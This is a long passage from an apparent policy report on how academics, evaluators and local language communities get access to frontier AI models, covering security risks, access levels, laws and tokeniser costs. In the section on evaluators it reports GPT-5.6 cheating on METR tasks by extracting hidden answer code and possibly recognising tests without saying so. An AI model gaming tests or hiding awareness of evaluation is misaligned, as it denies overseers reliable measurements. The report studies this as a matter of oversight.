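Researchers with public computing time can run an open-weight model on machines that no AI company controls. They can fine-tune it, read its activations and try to break its safeguards without risking an account suspension. The extra hardware also lets them run larger models. DeepSeek-V3.1 doesn't fit on the four GPUs a typical academic has, but at one byte per weight it would fit on sixteen 80-gigabyte chips with memory left over.

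The NAIRR pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer, while 20,000 researchers joined OpenAI's programme in under four months. The public scheme has reached few academics so far, although the two figures aren't really comparable, because a chat seat costs much less to provide than time on a large computer and lets researchers do much less.

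Public ownership doesn't guarantee fair access either. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive in the United States, made up about 71 per cent of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. The NAIRR pilot's public terms also had some of the same gaps as the companies' terms. Lavinda found no stated duration and no measure of use or results. The figure of 900 teams is a count of awards, like the companies' counts of seats.

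Public schemes can also run out of money. The National Science Foundation's current award for ACCESS, another programme that allocates computing time, ends in 2027. In September 2026, the foundation gave $35 million to set up an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, for a permanent version of NAIRR. Allen and Taufer think this is the time to ask whether the new resource will reach universities with less money, and whether researchers there know how to use it.

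Public hardware cannot give academics the weights of Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. A public agency could buy API credits and let independent reviewers distribute them, so that the companies would no longer choose which researchers receive them. The researchers would still need the companies' permission for anything beyond ordinary use. An agency that bought credits for thousands of academics could try to negotiate additional terms, such as a promise not to suspend their accounts for approved red teaming, or notice before a model changes.

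## Why do developers restrict access, and could safer arrangements replace the restrictions?

OpenAI doesn't sell access to GPT-6.2 Astra's activations, so universities can't buy it however much public funding they receive. Developers worry that outsiders could use a model to cause harm, steal it, copy it or find out how the company built it. Outside research can also expose users' conversations and take up staff time. Different kinds of access carry different risks, so a concern that justifies keeping the weights private may not justify withholding token probabilities.

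### Misuse in biology and cybersecurity

The case for caution is strongest in biology. An engineered virus could kill millions of people, and nobody could recall it. If a developer gives 100 laboratories a version of its model that never refuses, it has to trust everyone who works there and hope that nobody steals their passwords. Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with biology for this reason.

Models beat experts on some written biology tests, but that doesn't show whether they could help a beginner do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.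 Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five without them (6.6 per cent). The models may have helped people grow cells, since 68.8 per cent succeeded with a model and 55.3 per cent without, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. The models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

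This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Models may therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

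The models are also more than a year old, and 40 per cent of the people who had them never uploaded an image for advice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 didn't give most beginners the skills of a virologist. It provides little evidence about what Fable 5.2 could do for a trained biologist, the kind of person a vetting scheme would admit.

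Criminals have already used models for cyberattacks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, cite an Anthropic report from August 2025 about attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services. The attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to find targets, steal passwords and break into networks. Claude Code is an ordinary commercial product, so stricter rules for researchers would not have prevented this. Criminals can also avoid closed models. In 2023 one sold WormGPT, a hacking assistant he said he had made by fine-tuning an open model.

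Wide access also helps the people who defend computer systems. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, quotes OpenAI's view that broad access to cybersecurity capabilities has "important safety benefits". OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a compromise in which trusted defenders get the most sensitive abilities in cybersecurity and biology, while the public gets the model with safeguards, including classifiers that read its activations and can stop an unsafe answer midway. The case for openness is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, because a software company can often fix a flaw within days, whereas a new vaccine takes months.

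### Theft, copying and trade secrets

In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Of the security failures Hurel and colleagues describe, this one involved access closest to what academics ask for. Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals, and the developer can't take the file back.

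That is a strong reason not to send researchers the weights, but few studies need the weights to leave the company. Researchers can compute gradients and patch activations on the developer's machines. The argument also weakens as a model ages. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, drops its security requirements for any model that is less capable than one with downloadable weights. By that test, most closed models more than a year old no longer need these protections.

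Distillation lets a competitor copy some of a model's abilities without the weights. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with large numbers of automated queries. Token probabilities make copying easier because they show how the model ranks many possible words, not only the one it picked. But plain text, which every paying customer gets, is enough. Developers can cap the number of queries and look for suspicious patterns.

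Hurel and colleagues also suggest contracts that ban "distillation-style" logging during an evaluation. Such a ban could stop researchers from publishing the model's raw replies. A narrower clause could forbid training a competing model on the replies but allow researchers to publish them up to an agreed volume.

Outsiders can learn a company's design secrets without stealing the model. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Carlini and colleagues, who used token probabilities to work out how many numbers a model uses internally for each token. The trick relies on the model's last step, which computes the logits:

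z = Wh

Here h is the list of d numbers that the model has computed for the latest token, W is a fixed table of weights, and z contains one logit for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-NeoX-20B, z has about 50,000 entries but d is only 6,144. Across any number of prompts, z can vary in at most d independent directions. An outsider can therefore learn d by collecting more than d of these logit lists and counting the independent directions among them.

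Someone who knows d is still far from able to rebuild the model, and a developer can hide d by returning fewer or less precise probabilities. Details of how a company selects its training data are more valuable, and an evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally pass them from one to another. But employees know far more than evaluators. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's AI supercomputers, and Google still lets its staff work with those machines.

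### Users' privacy and staff time

Privacy is mainly a reason to restrict access to usage logs and training data. Someone who asked a chatbot about an embarrassing illness didn't agree to let a sociologist read the conversation, and removing their name may not hide their identity if the text mentions a small town and an unusual job.

For many questions, though, the sociologist doesn't need to read anything. She could send the developer a program that counts conversations about medication and get back only the total. Hurel and colleagues list differential privacy among their proposed controls. This method adds random noise to each result:

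reported count = true count + Laplace(1/ε)

The second term is a random number from a Laplace distribution centred on zero. A smaller ε adds more noise and so gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 14. If each person contributes at most one conversation, this is enough to hide whether any particular person is in the data. It hardly changes a count of 20,000 but would make a count of 12 useless, so the method doesn't suit research on rare problems. Repeated questions also weaken the protection, so the developer has to limit them. A researcher who needs the full text can ask users to donate their own conversations.

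Providing access also takes staff time, because someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and watch for misuse. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have few people with the right experience. They suggest common standards to shorten negotiations and a single contact person for each evaluation. That could work for a dozen evaluators, but not for the 20,000 scientists who had joined OpenAI's free programme by November.

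Limited staff time justifies a queue for supervised work. It is also a good argument for automated interfaces, which need little extra staff time for each additional user. Developers may build these interfaces for their own use, since a company with thousands of employees will want most of them to be able to run experiments without being able to copy or misuse the model.

### What could replace the restrictions?

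A research API would extend structured access to people who study models. Approved researchers could test a probe or fine-tune a private copy of a model on the developer's machines. The developer could log every operation and set accounts to expire automatically, but it would still have to decide which results researchers may export.

Developers can also offer different levels of access to different people. Anthropic does this for biologists and security specialists, after checking who they are and what they plan to do. But checking people isn't enough if somebody can steal their logins. Hurel and colleagues describe an August 2025 attack in which hackers stole access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records, and used the tokens to copy those records. An academic with access to an unrestricted model would need at least a hardware security key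 and a login that expires when the project ends.

Secure enclaves let outsiders test a model without either side having to trust the other with its secrets. An enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. A hospital could put confidential test questions into one, the developer could put in its model, and only the score would come out. But Charnock and colleagues note that all parties still have to be online at the same time, and that tools of this kind need to become more efficient before companies can use them reliably at scale.

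Some material is too sensitive even for these arrangements. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026) suggest showing it to part of an audit team at the company's offices, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers. On-site work suits a small professional team better than a lecturer in Nairobi, who would need a visa, a travel grant and someone to teach her classes. She also might not be allowed to publish what she found.

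### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues describe evaluators' access along three dimensions: what they can do with the model, what the company tells them, and how long they have. They combine these into three access levels, each including everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and outputs, raw reasoning, training snapshots, a version without refusals, filters that evaluators can switch off | Fine-tuning on chosen data, token probabilities, choice of sampling method, filters' responses | Activations, gradients, custom loss functions, direct access to filters |
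| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, summary of internal tests, how well safeguards perform | Tool and sampling settings, detailed test methods | Breakdown of datasets, full internal test reports, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| When it might suit | A minor update or low-risk model | A large jump in ability | A release that depends on the result |

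More access of one kind can't fully make up for too little of another. An evaluator who has access to gradients but only three days to work probably won't have time to use them. An evaluator who has read all the training data may still miss a hidden trigger if she can only send prompts.

Charnock and colleagues think companies could clearly provide AL2 access. OpenAI's past practice supports this view, since it sold fine-tuning and returned token probabilities for years. AL3 access would be new, since Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators testing white-box methods on a closed model.

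The time requirement may be the hardest to meet. Twenty working days is four weeks, twice the gap between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. The model can also change during testing, so the evaluators' findings may describe a version the company never releases. Evaluators could partly avoid these problems by preparing their tests on the previous model.

### The RUSI task force's matrix

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for a task force at RUSI, which consulted 39 experts with support from Google. Its main product is a matrix that compares eight kinds of access with eight security risks. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. These are some of the ratings:

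| Kind of access | Model theft | Rebuilding its abilities | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

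The matrix helps a developer match precautions to a request. A researcher who wants to read activations needs an environment where she can't export the weights, while one who wants internal test results mostly needs secure storage.

Hurel and colleagues' ratings are less helpful for deciding whom to admit, because they don't measure the extra risk of admitting one more person. They rate prompt access as a high risk for bypassing safeguards, but millions of customers can already send prompts, so giving a linguist the same access adds almost no risk. Their rating for tampering is based on a lasting change that affects every later user, which can't happen if the researcher works on a separate copy.

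The ratings come from expert judgement, published research and reported incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Most of their examples didn't involve outside evaluators. Companies rarely publish such incidents, so nobody can say how often evaluators cause leaks. The matrix also leaves out the benefits of access, which a developer would need to weigh against the risks.

### What evaluators receive in practice

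External evaluators get much more access than academics, but often less than AL1 requires. Outside testers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week, about a quarter of the time AL1 requires. Government institutes sometimes get unusual access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart several versions of their filters, along with details of how the filters work and where they had failed.

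METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, describes its access to GPT-5.6 Sol unusually clearly. OpenAI gave it API access to the final model and a "railfree" version. OpenAI also shared the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its coding tool, and answered questions about risk. This access is close to AL1 for the model itself. METR doesn't mention token probabilities, fine-tuning or activations.

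METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. METR had good enough access to test the model without safeguards, but that access couldn't make up for tasks that the model could exploit.

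METR also couldn't check whether models are learning to hide bad behaviour from the company's monitoring, which it said would require deep access to internal systems. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo Research, which also had early access, found that GPT-5.6 was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say that it was being tested. It may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. Evaluators who could read its activations would have a better chance of telling which.

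METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions and that it understood the purpose was to check for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees contracts between developers and evaluators, and that developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published.

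### What the law requires

The European Code of Practice goes furthest. It is voluntary, but regulators will assume that companies following it comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Before releasing a model, companies that sign must have it tested for systemic risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, by independent external evaluators with suitable expertise and security. They must give the evaluators "adequate" access, which can include activations, gradients and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests.

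A company can skip outside testing if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified testers, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

The code offers more to academics after a model is released. Companies must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria for choosing applicants. They can't punish evaluators for publishing or train on their prompts without permission, and they can't normally delay publication by more than 30 working days. Evaluators must follow rules on matters such as user data and public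 safety.

A university group could apply under these rules, but it has no right to a place. The company decides how many evaluators are adequate, and the measure provides no appeal for applicants the company rejects. Access is also meant for studying systemic risks, so a linguist who wants to know why a model writes poor Swahili would probably not qualify. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models and request access to them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but academics can't use that power.

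The American laws require less outside access. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report the extent to which they involved third-party evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A developer can comply by reporting that it involved none. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the lack of a robust verification requirement. The law mainly offers researchers a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud that the California Legislature says would expand "safe and equitable" AI research. CalCompute would provide computing power, but not access to closed models.

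New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Neither duty lets outsiders test a model. Illinois has a stricter law, which the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors will need some internal access to these companies, but that doesn't entitle university laboratories to the same access.

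None of these laws gives academics a right to study a frontier model. The EU's Digital Services Act creates a similar right for online platforms, requiring very large ones to share data with vetted researchers who study systemic risks. An equivalent for AI would need an independent body to approve researchers, so that a company couldn't turn away those who want to study its model.

### When is vetting enough?

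Developers have good reason to refuse everyone in two cases. They shouldn't give out copies of the weights of their strongest closed models, because a leak can't be undone and researchers can do nearly all the same work remotely. They also shouldn't release users' private conversations without consent.

Vetting researchers is enough of a safeguard for most of the access they want for studying models. Fine-tuning, access to activations and a version of the model without refusals could all be dangerous if misused, but developers already trust employees and some evaluators with them. Developers could start by giving a few dozen university groups access to a model hosted on the developers' servers, then add more groups if nothing goes wrong. Biology needs the strictest checks, but a group that studies flattery could work with the biology filters left on.

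For some kinds of access, even vetting is hard to justify. Publishing the date of each change to a model or its safeguards helps an attacker very little. And once an open-weight model has surpassed a closed one in dangerous skills as well as general ability, a criminal can download the open model and train away its refusals, so the closed model's developer could give almost any researcher access to it through an API. The developer might still want to protect trade secrets or avoid the expense, but those are commercial reasons, and public funding could cover the expense.

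## What can local communities study and build with the models they can reach?

Companies that vet researchers usually look for an affiliation with a university or security firm, which many groups with a good use for AI lack. Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand charity that belongs to five Māori tribes according to RNZ, began as a radio station and now builds speech recognition for the Māori language. In Okinawa, speakers of Ikema, an endangered language, have helped linguists make a similar tool. "Local communities" here means speakers of languages with little digital text, Indigenous organisations, and regional research groups with little computing power.

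### Getting an account and paying for it

Developers sell their models only in countries they support, so groups elsewhere can't buy access. Groups in supported countries can still lose it, as they did in June after the US directive on foreign nationals. Access can also depend on vetting. OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, to "trusted" users. The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani group, responded in *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026), asking who decides which users are legitimate and how researchers outside Western institutions would fare. The piece includes no example of a researcher whom OpenAI turned away.

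Companies bill for their APIs in dollars, so a fall in the local currency can raise the cost even when list prices stay the same. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, gives rates of about 900 naira to the dollar in January 2024 and 1,360 in June 2026. At those rates, a $50 experiment would have risen from 45,000 naira to 68,000.

Chesterman and Loy add that researchers in poorer institutions can't always count on reliable internet or electricity. A downloaded model works without a connection, but it still needs electricity and a good computer.

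### The same text in English and in Odia

Speakers of some languages also pay more for the same text because it splits into more tokens. The makers of a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, usually start with single bytes and repeatedly merge the most common pairs in a large collection of text. English dominates these collections, so common English words become single tokens while words in rarer scripts remain split into smaller pieces. A letter in Odia, a language of eastern India, takes three bytes in the standard encoding and can therefore become as many as three tokens.

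Researchers measure the effect by counting the tokens in translations of the same text:

P = tokens in the other language / tokens in English

If a text takes five times as many tokens as its English version (P = 5), it costs five times as much at the same price per token, and only a fifth as much of it fits into the model's context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) calculates P from 2,009 professionally translated sentences in the languages of India, and *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) calculates it from 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

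| Language | GPT-4's tokeniser | GPT-4o and GPT-5's tokeniser | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Santali (Ol Chiki script) | 12.76 | 13.72 | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.42 | Câmara |
| Guarani | 2.53 | 2.11 | Câmara |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 3.14 | Câmara |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 | Câmara |

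Suppose a research group in Odisha wants GPT-5 to summarise 10,000 interview passages. In English, each passage would take 800 tokens and each summary 400. On 5 November 2026 GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the job would cost $50 in English and about $250 in Odia. With GPT-4's older tokeniser and the same prices, the Odia version would cost $624.

The newer tokeniser has narrowed the gap a lot, but Odia speakers still pay five times as much. The group could cut its bill to about $90 by asking for the summaries in English, which would work for researchers who read English but not for a chatbot serving Odia speakers. These figures are estimates because interviews may split into tokens differently from translated sentences.

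Of the 25 combinations of language and script that Arimbur and colleagues tested, 24 became cheaper with OpenAI's newer tokeniser. Santali got slightly worse.

The gap also depends on which model the group uses. On Khmer news, *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) found a ratio of 14.32 for Mistral's tokeniser, 3.24 for OpenAI's and 2.43 for Google's open-weight Gemma 3. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Bengali took about 4.5 times as many tokens as English on two open-weight models but only 1.56 times as many on GPT-4o. The paper warns that people who run such models offline to save money will need more memory and fit less text into the context window. This is true of those two models, but Gemma 3's result on Khmer shows that an open-weight model can also have a good tokeniser.

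Even English text can cost more on one model than on another with the same list price, because their tokenisers split it into different numbers of tokens. Serval counted about 84,000 tokens for a set of English news articles with Claude Fable 5.1's tokeniser, against 52,000 to 54,000 with the others. A group that compares only prices per million tokens could easily choose the more expensive model.

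Some published figures can mislead because they count tokens per word instead of per text. Somide's per-word figures for OpenAI's newer tokeniser are higher for Zulu (2.26) than for Yoruba (1.85). Câmara's counts for the same text in each language reverse the order, with Zulu at 1.62 and Yoruba at 3.14. The two sources use different texts, but much of the reversal probably comes from Zulu's long words, each of which carries the meaning of several English words.

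Small groups can do this kind of research themselves. OpenAI and the makers of open-weight models publish their tokenisers, and Somide released a tool that runs on an ordinary processor. Serval measured Claude's tokeniser, which isn't public, by sending 7,991 requests to Anthropic's free token-counting service.

### How well do frontier models handle these languages?

A low price for using a model in a language doesn't mean that the model performs well in it. Somide compared token counts with GPT-4o's published scores on tests of knowledge, logical inference and mathematics in 15 African languages. The average score was 74.4 per cent in Swahili, 59.3 in Amharic and 37.0 in Wolof, although Wolof needs far fewer tokens than Amharic. Somide found almost no correlation between cost and accuracy (r = 0.04) and suggests that accuracy depends more on how much of a language was in the training data.

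Serval cites a study by Lundin and colleagues that found the opposite. Across 16 African languages, more tokens per word went with lower accuracy. Somide's 15 languages are too few to rule out a moderate link, so the advice that builders can pick the cheapest tokeniser without losing accuracy seems too confident. Builders should test the model on their own task first. The GPT-4o scores are also from an August 2024 version, and newer models may do better.

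Closed models still seem to have an advantage on general tasks. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compared three popular models on translation, reading comprehension and sorting texts by topic. African languages had the lowest average scores of any region on all three models, and closed models tended to beat open ones. The report suggests that the companies behind closed models may have more or better training data, but says the reasons aren't clear.

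A small model made for one job can do that job much better than a frontier model. *AfroScope* (2026) tested whether models could tell which African language a text was in, which people need to know when they collect web text to train other models. On a test covering 640 languages, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.4 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken labels. An older specialised system scored 69.1, and AfroScope's models reached 97.7.

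AfroScope's models had an advantage because they were trained on data from the same collection as the test. On translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 117 languages, the best version scored only 77.9. Their lead over Claude is still large, which suggests that a community with one well-defined problem may not need a frontier model.

Communities can also find out which models serve them best. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) proposes testing models for use in Namibia on Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two forms of Oshiwambo. The researchers plan to query GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and others through APIs, and to run open-weight models on their own hardware, compressing the models where necessary. They want to learn whether Namibia could rely on a model that runs locally. Testing the closed models requires only black-box access and enough money for the queries.

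### Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser

Te Hiku needed recordings more than a powerful model. Mahelona and Jones (2020) describe in *Indigenous ASR* how it collected more than 300 hours of labelled Māori speech in ten days. Over 2,500 people signed up and read more than 200,000 phrases, according to Nvidia's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. Te Hiku then trained its first speech recogniser with Mozilla's open toolkit DeepSpeech, and later moved to an Nvidia toolkit.

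Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, while the word error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent. The usual formula is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words in the correct transcript.

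Eleven people worked on the data science project, nine of them Indigenous. Engineers checked the error rate, and language specialists read the transcripts. One new version had a lower error rate but no longer handled the local accent properly. Many speakers in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h", so "whakarongo" (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier versions had spelt such words correctly, but the new one wrote "whakamua" (forward) as "haka mua", which makes no sense.

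The specialists refused to release it. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English speech had caused the problem. They fixed it by adding about 90 hours of speech with plenty of regional variation and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. An outside company looking only at the error rate would probably have released the faulty version.

Few communities could copy the whole project. Te Hiku had been archiving its broadcasts since 1990. A New Zealand government science fund is supporting Papa Reo, Te Hiku's wider language technology programme, for seven years from 2020. Scoop reported the award as 13 million New Zealand dollars, or nearly 2 million a year.

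Te Hiku built all this without access to a frontier language model. It needed computers and software that it could train on its own data. A closed transcription service might have been quicker to set up, but Te Hiku would have had to send its recordings to the company that ran the service, and it couldn't have fixed the "wh" problem without that company's help.

Te Hiku had a strong open alternative in Whisper, a speech model that OpenAI released in September 2022 and that anyone can download. According to Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, Te Hiku fine-tuned Whisper for Māori and New Zealand English and greatly reduced its errors, but said it wouldn't use such a model in its products because of ethical problems with where the training data came from.

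### Projects with less data

Linguists on the Ikema project built a speech recogniser with much less. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages* (2026) describes the recogniser, which was trained on 6.33 hours of speech recorded with the community and gets 14.8 per cent of characters wrong. That figure isn't comparable with Te Hiku's error rate of 10 per cent of words, because if character errors were spread at random, more than half of all five-letter words would contain one.

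A linguist can still correct a rough transcript faster than she can type one from scratch, and the researchers built the recogniser into ELAN, a program for annotating recordings. A closed model would have been an adequate substitute only if it could already transcribe Ikema or its developer let the researchers train it. Other communities have many open models to start from. *PazaBench* (2026) compares 52 publicly available speech models on African languages that have little data.

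Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, has contributed translated texts for training and testing models. Its collection of news translations covers 14 of the 22 language varieties in Somide's study, including Nigerian Pidgin, which the main test collection lacks. Making such a collection takes time and fluent speakers, but no access to model internals. A frontier model could draft the translations, but people would have to check them, since a model's own translations are a poor standard for judging models. Once the texts exist, anyone with an API account can use them to test a closed model.

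### Adapting a foreign model or building a regional one

Groups that want a chatbot in their own language can fine-tune an open-weight model. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, describe several methods that make this cheaper. One of them, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction:

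W′ = W + BA

W is one of the model's tables of weights. If it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, the group would train only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many. When researchers also stored the weights less precisely, fine-tuning needed about one-fifteenth of the memory.

Groups can also share the work. Researchers have combined a model fine-tuned on a language with one fine-tuned on a task to produce a model that can do the task in that language. Chan and colleagues doubt that one company could provide separate versions for hundreds of languages, but think open collectives could.

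Câmara is more sceptical. He argues that many "national" or "sovereign" models are foreign ones with some local fine-tuning, and that they inherit most of their knowledge, their cultural assumptions and their tokeniser from the original. He cites evidence that models learn new facts slowly through fine-tuning and make up more false ones as they learn them. He founded a company that develops language models, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

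The Indian company Sarvam AI's models provide good evidence for Câmara's view, at least on tokenisers. Arimbur and colleagues found that the company's Sarvam-M model splits text exactly as Mistral's model does, because it is based on Mistral's tokeniser. Odia takes 12.93 times as many tokens as English. For Sarvam 105B, an open-weight model, the company used a different tokeniser with a vocabulary about twice as large, and the ratio fell to 1.43. For Santali, it fell from 12.45 to 1.81.

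The 10,000 Odia summaries would cost about 515 rupees ($5.50) at Sarvam's prices, compared with $250 on GPT-5. Most of the saving comes from Sarvam's lower price per token. Arimbur and colleagues didn't compare the quality of the answers, so the cheaper summaries may be worse. They also assumed that Sarvam's paid service uses the same tokeniser as the published model, and they are developing their own tokeniser. Someone who wants good answers in Hindi might reasonably choose GPT-5, but an organisation serving Santali speakers has a strong reason to try Sarvam first, because outsiders can't replace a closed model's tokeniser.

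A tokeniser built for one language can also help with others in the region. Câmara tested Tucano, a Brazilian model whose vocabulary comes from Portuguese, and found a ratio of 1.61 for Guarani, better than the 2.11 for the best global tokeniser. Tucano's tokeniser works poorly for non-Latin scripts, where it replaces up to half of a text with a marker for unknown characters.

A developer can fix an unfair tokeniser most easily before training begins, since changing it later means retraining at least part of the model. *TokEval* (2026) presents a set of tests for tokenisers, and some of its experiments come from the development of the tokeniser for Apertus 2, the next version of Switzerland's fully open model. The tests include a measure of how unequally a tokeniser treats different languages. They cover 31 languages in 11 scripts, which leaves out most of the world's languages, as the paper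 acknowledges.

### Why some communities keep their data

Better models need more data, and some communities could provide it but don't want to. Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, reported that Whisper's training data included 1,381 hours of Māori. OpenAI took Whisper's training audio from the web. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, called it ground-breaking that one model could transcribe so many languages, but they objected to how OpenAI had built it.

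Money is one reason communities refuse to give companies their data. After Te Hiku built its first recogniser, companies offered to buy its data, and it turned them down. Peter-Lucas Jones, now Te Hiku's chief executive, recalled that the authorities had beaten the language out of his grandparents' generation and said, "now they want to sell our language back to us as a service" (Gazibara, *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*). In November 2026, Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, similarly warned that the value of the data will leave the community if people keep giving it to companies that don't care about them (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

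Consent requires more than a signed form. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* quotes an expert who says information about a family or tribe belongs to many people at once, so no individual can give it away. On quality, Jones told Scoop (2024) that global companies build their tools without proficient Māori speakers, and a learner who copies a badly pronounced synthetic voice may pass on its mistakes.

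Open release, which suits many academics, doesn't solve these problems. Te Hiku Media argues in its *Kaitiakitanga License*, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public tools and data, so better-equipped outsiders would gain the most. Te Hiku's contributors keep ownership of what they record, and the licence forbids using Te Hiku's tools for surveillance or discrimination. Outside developers who accept these conditions can use its speech tools through an API, much as they use closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

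Refusing to share an archive also has drawbacks for the community. Frontier models will probably stay weaker in Māori than they could be, and people who use them anyway will get worse answers. Outside researchers can't freely check or extend the work, and a licence can't stop a company from collecting recordings already on the web. But a community that waits can still share its archive later, and sharing can't be undone, so caution is reasonable even for a group that hopes to work with a developer one day. As a compromise, the Ikema researchers will release their recordings only after consulting the community.

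A community that wants to keep control of a model also needs somewhere to run it. *Maori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice that the researcher Keegan decided not to release publicly. He is discussing its guardianship with the speaker's three tribes. A Wellington company, Catalyst IT, has donated hosting and computing power for one year, after which someone will have to pay for them.

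## Does wider access let affected communities influence how models are developed?

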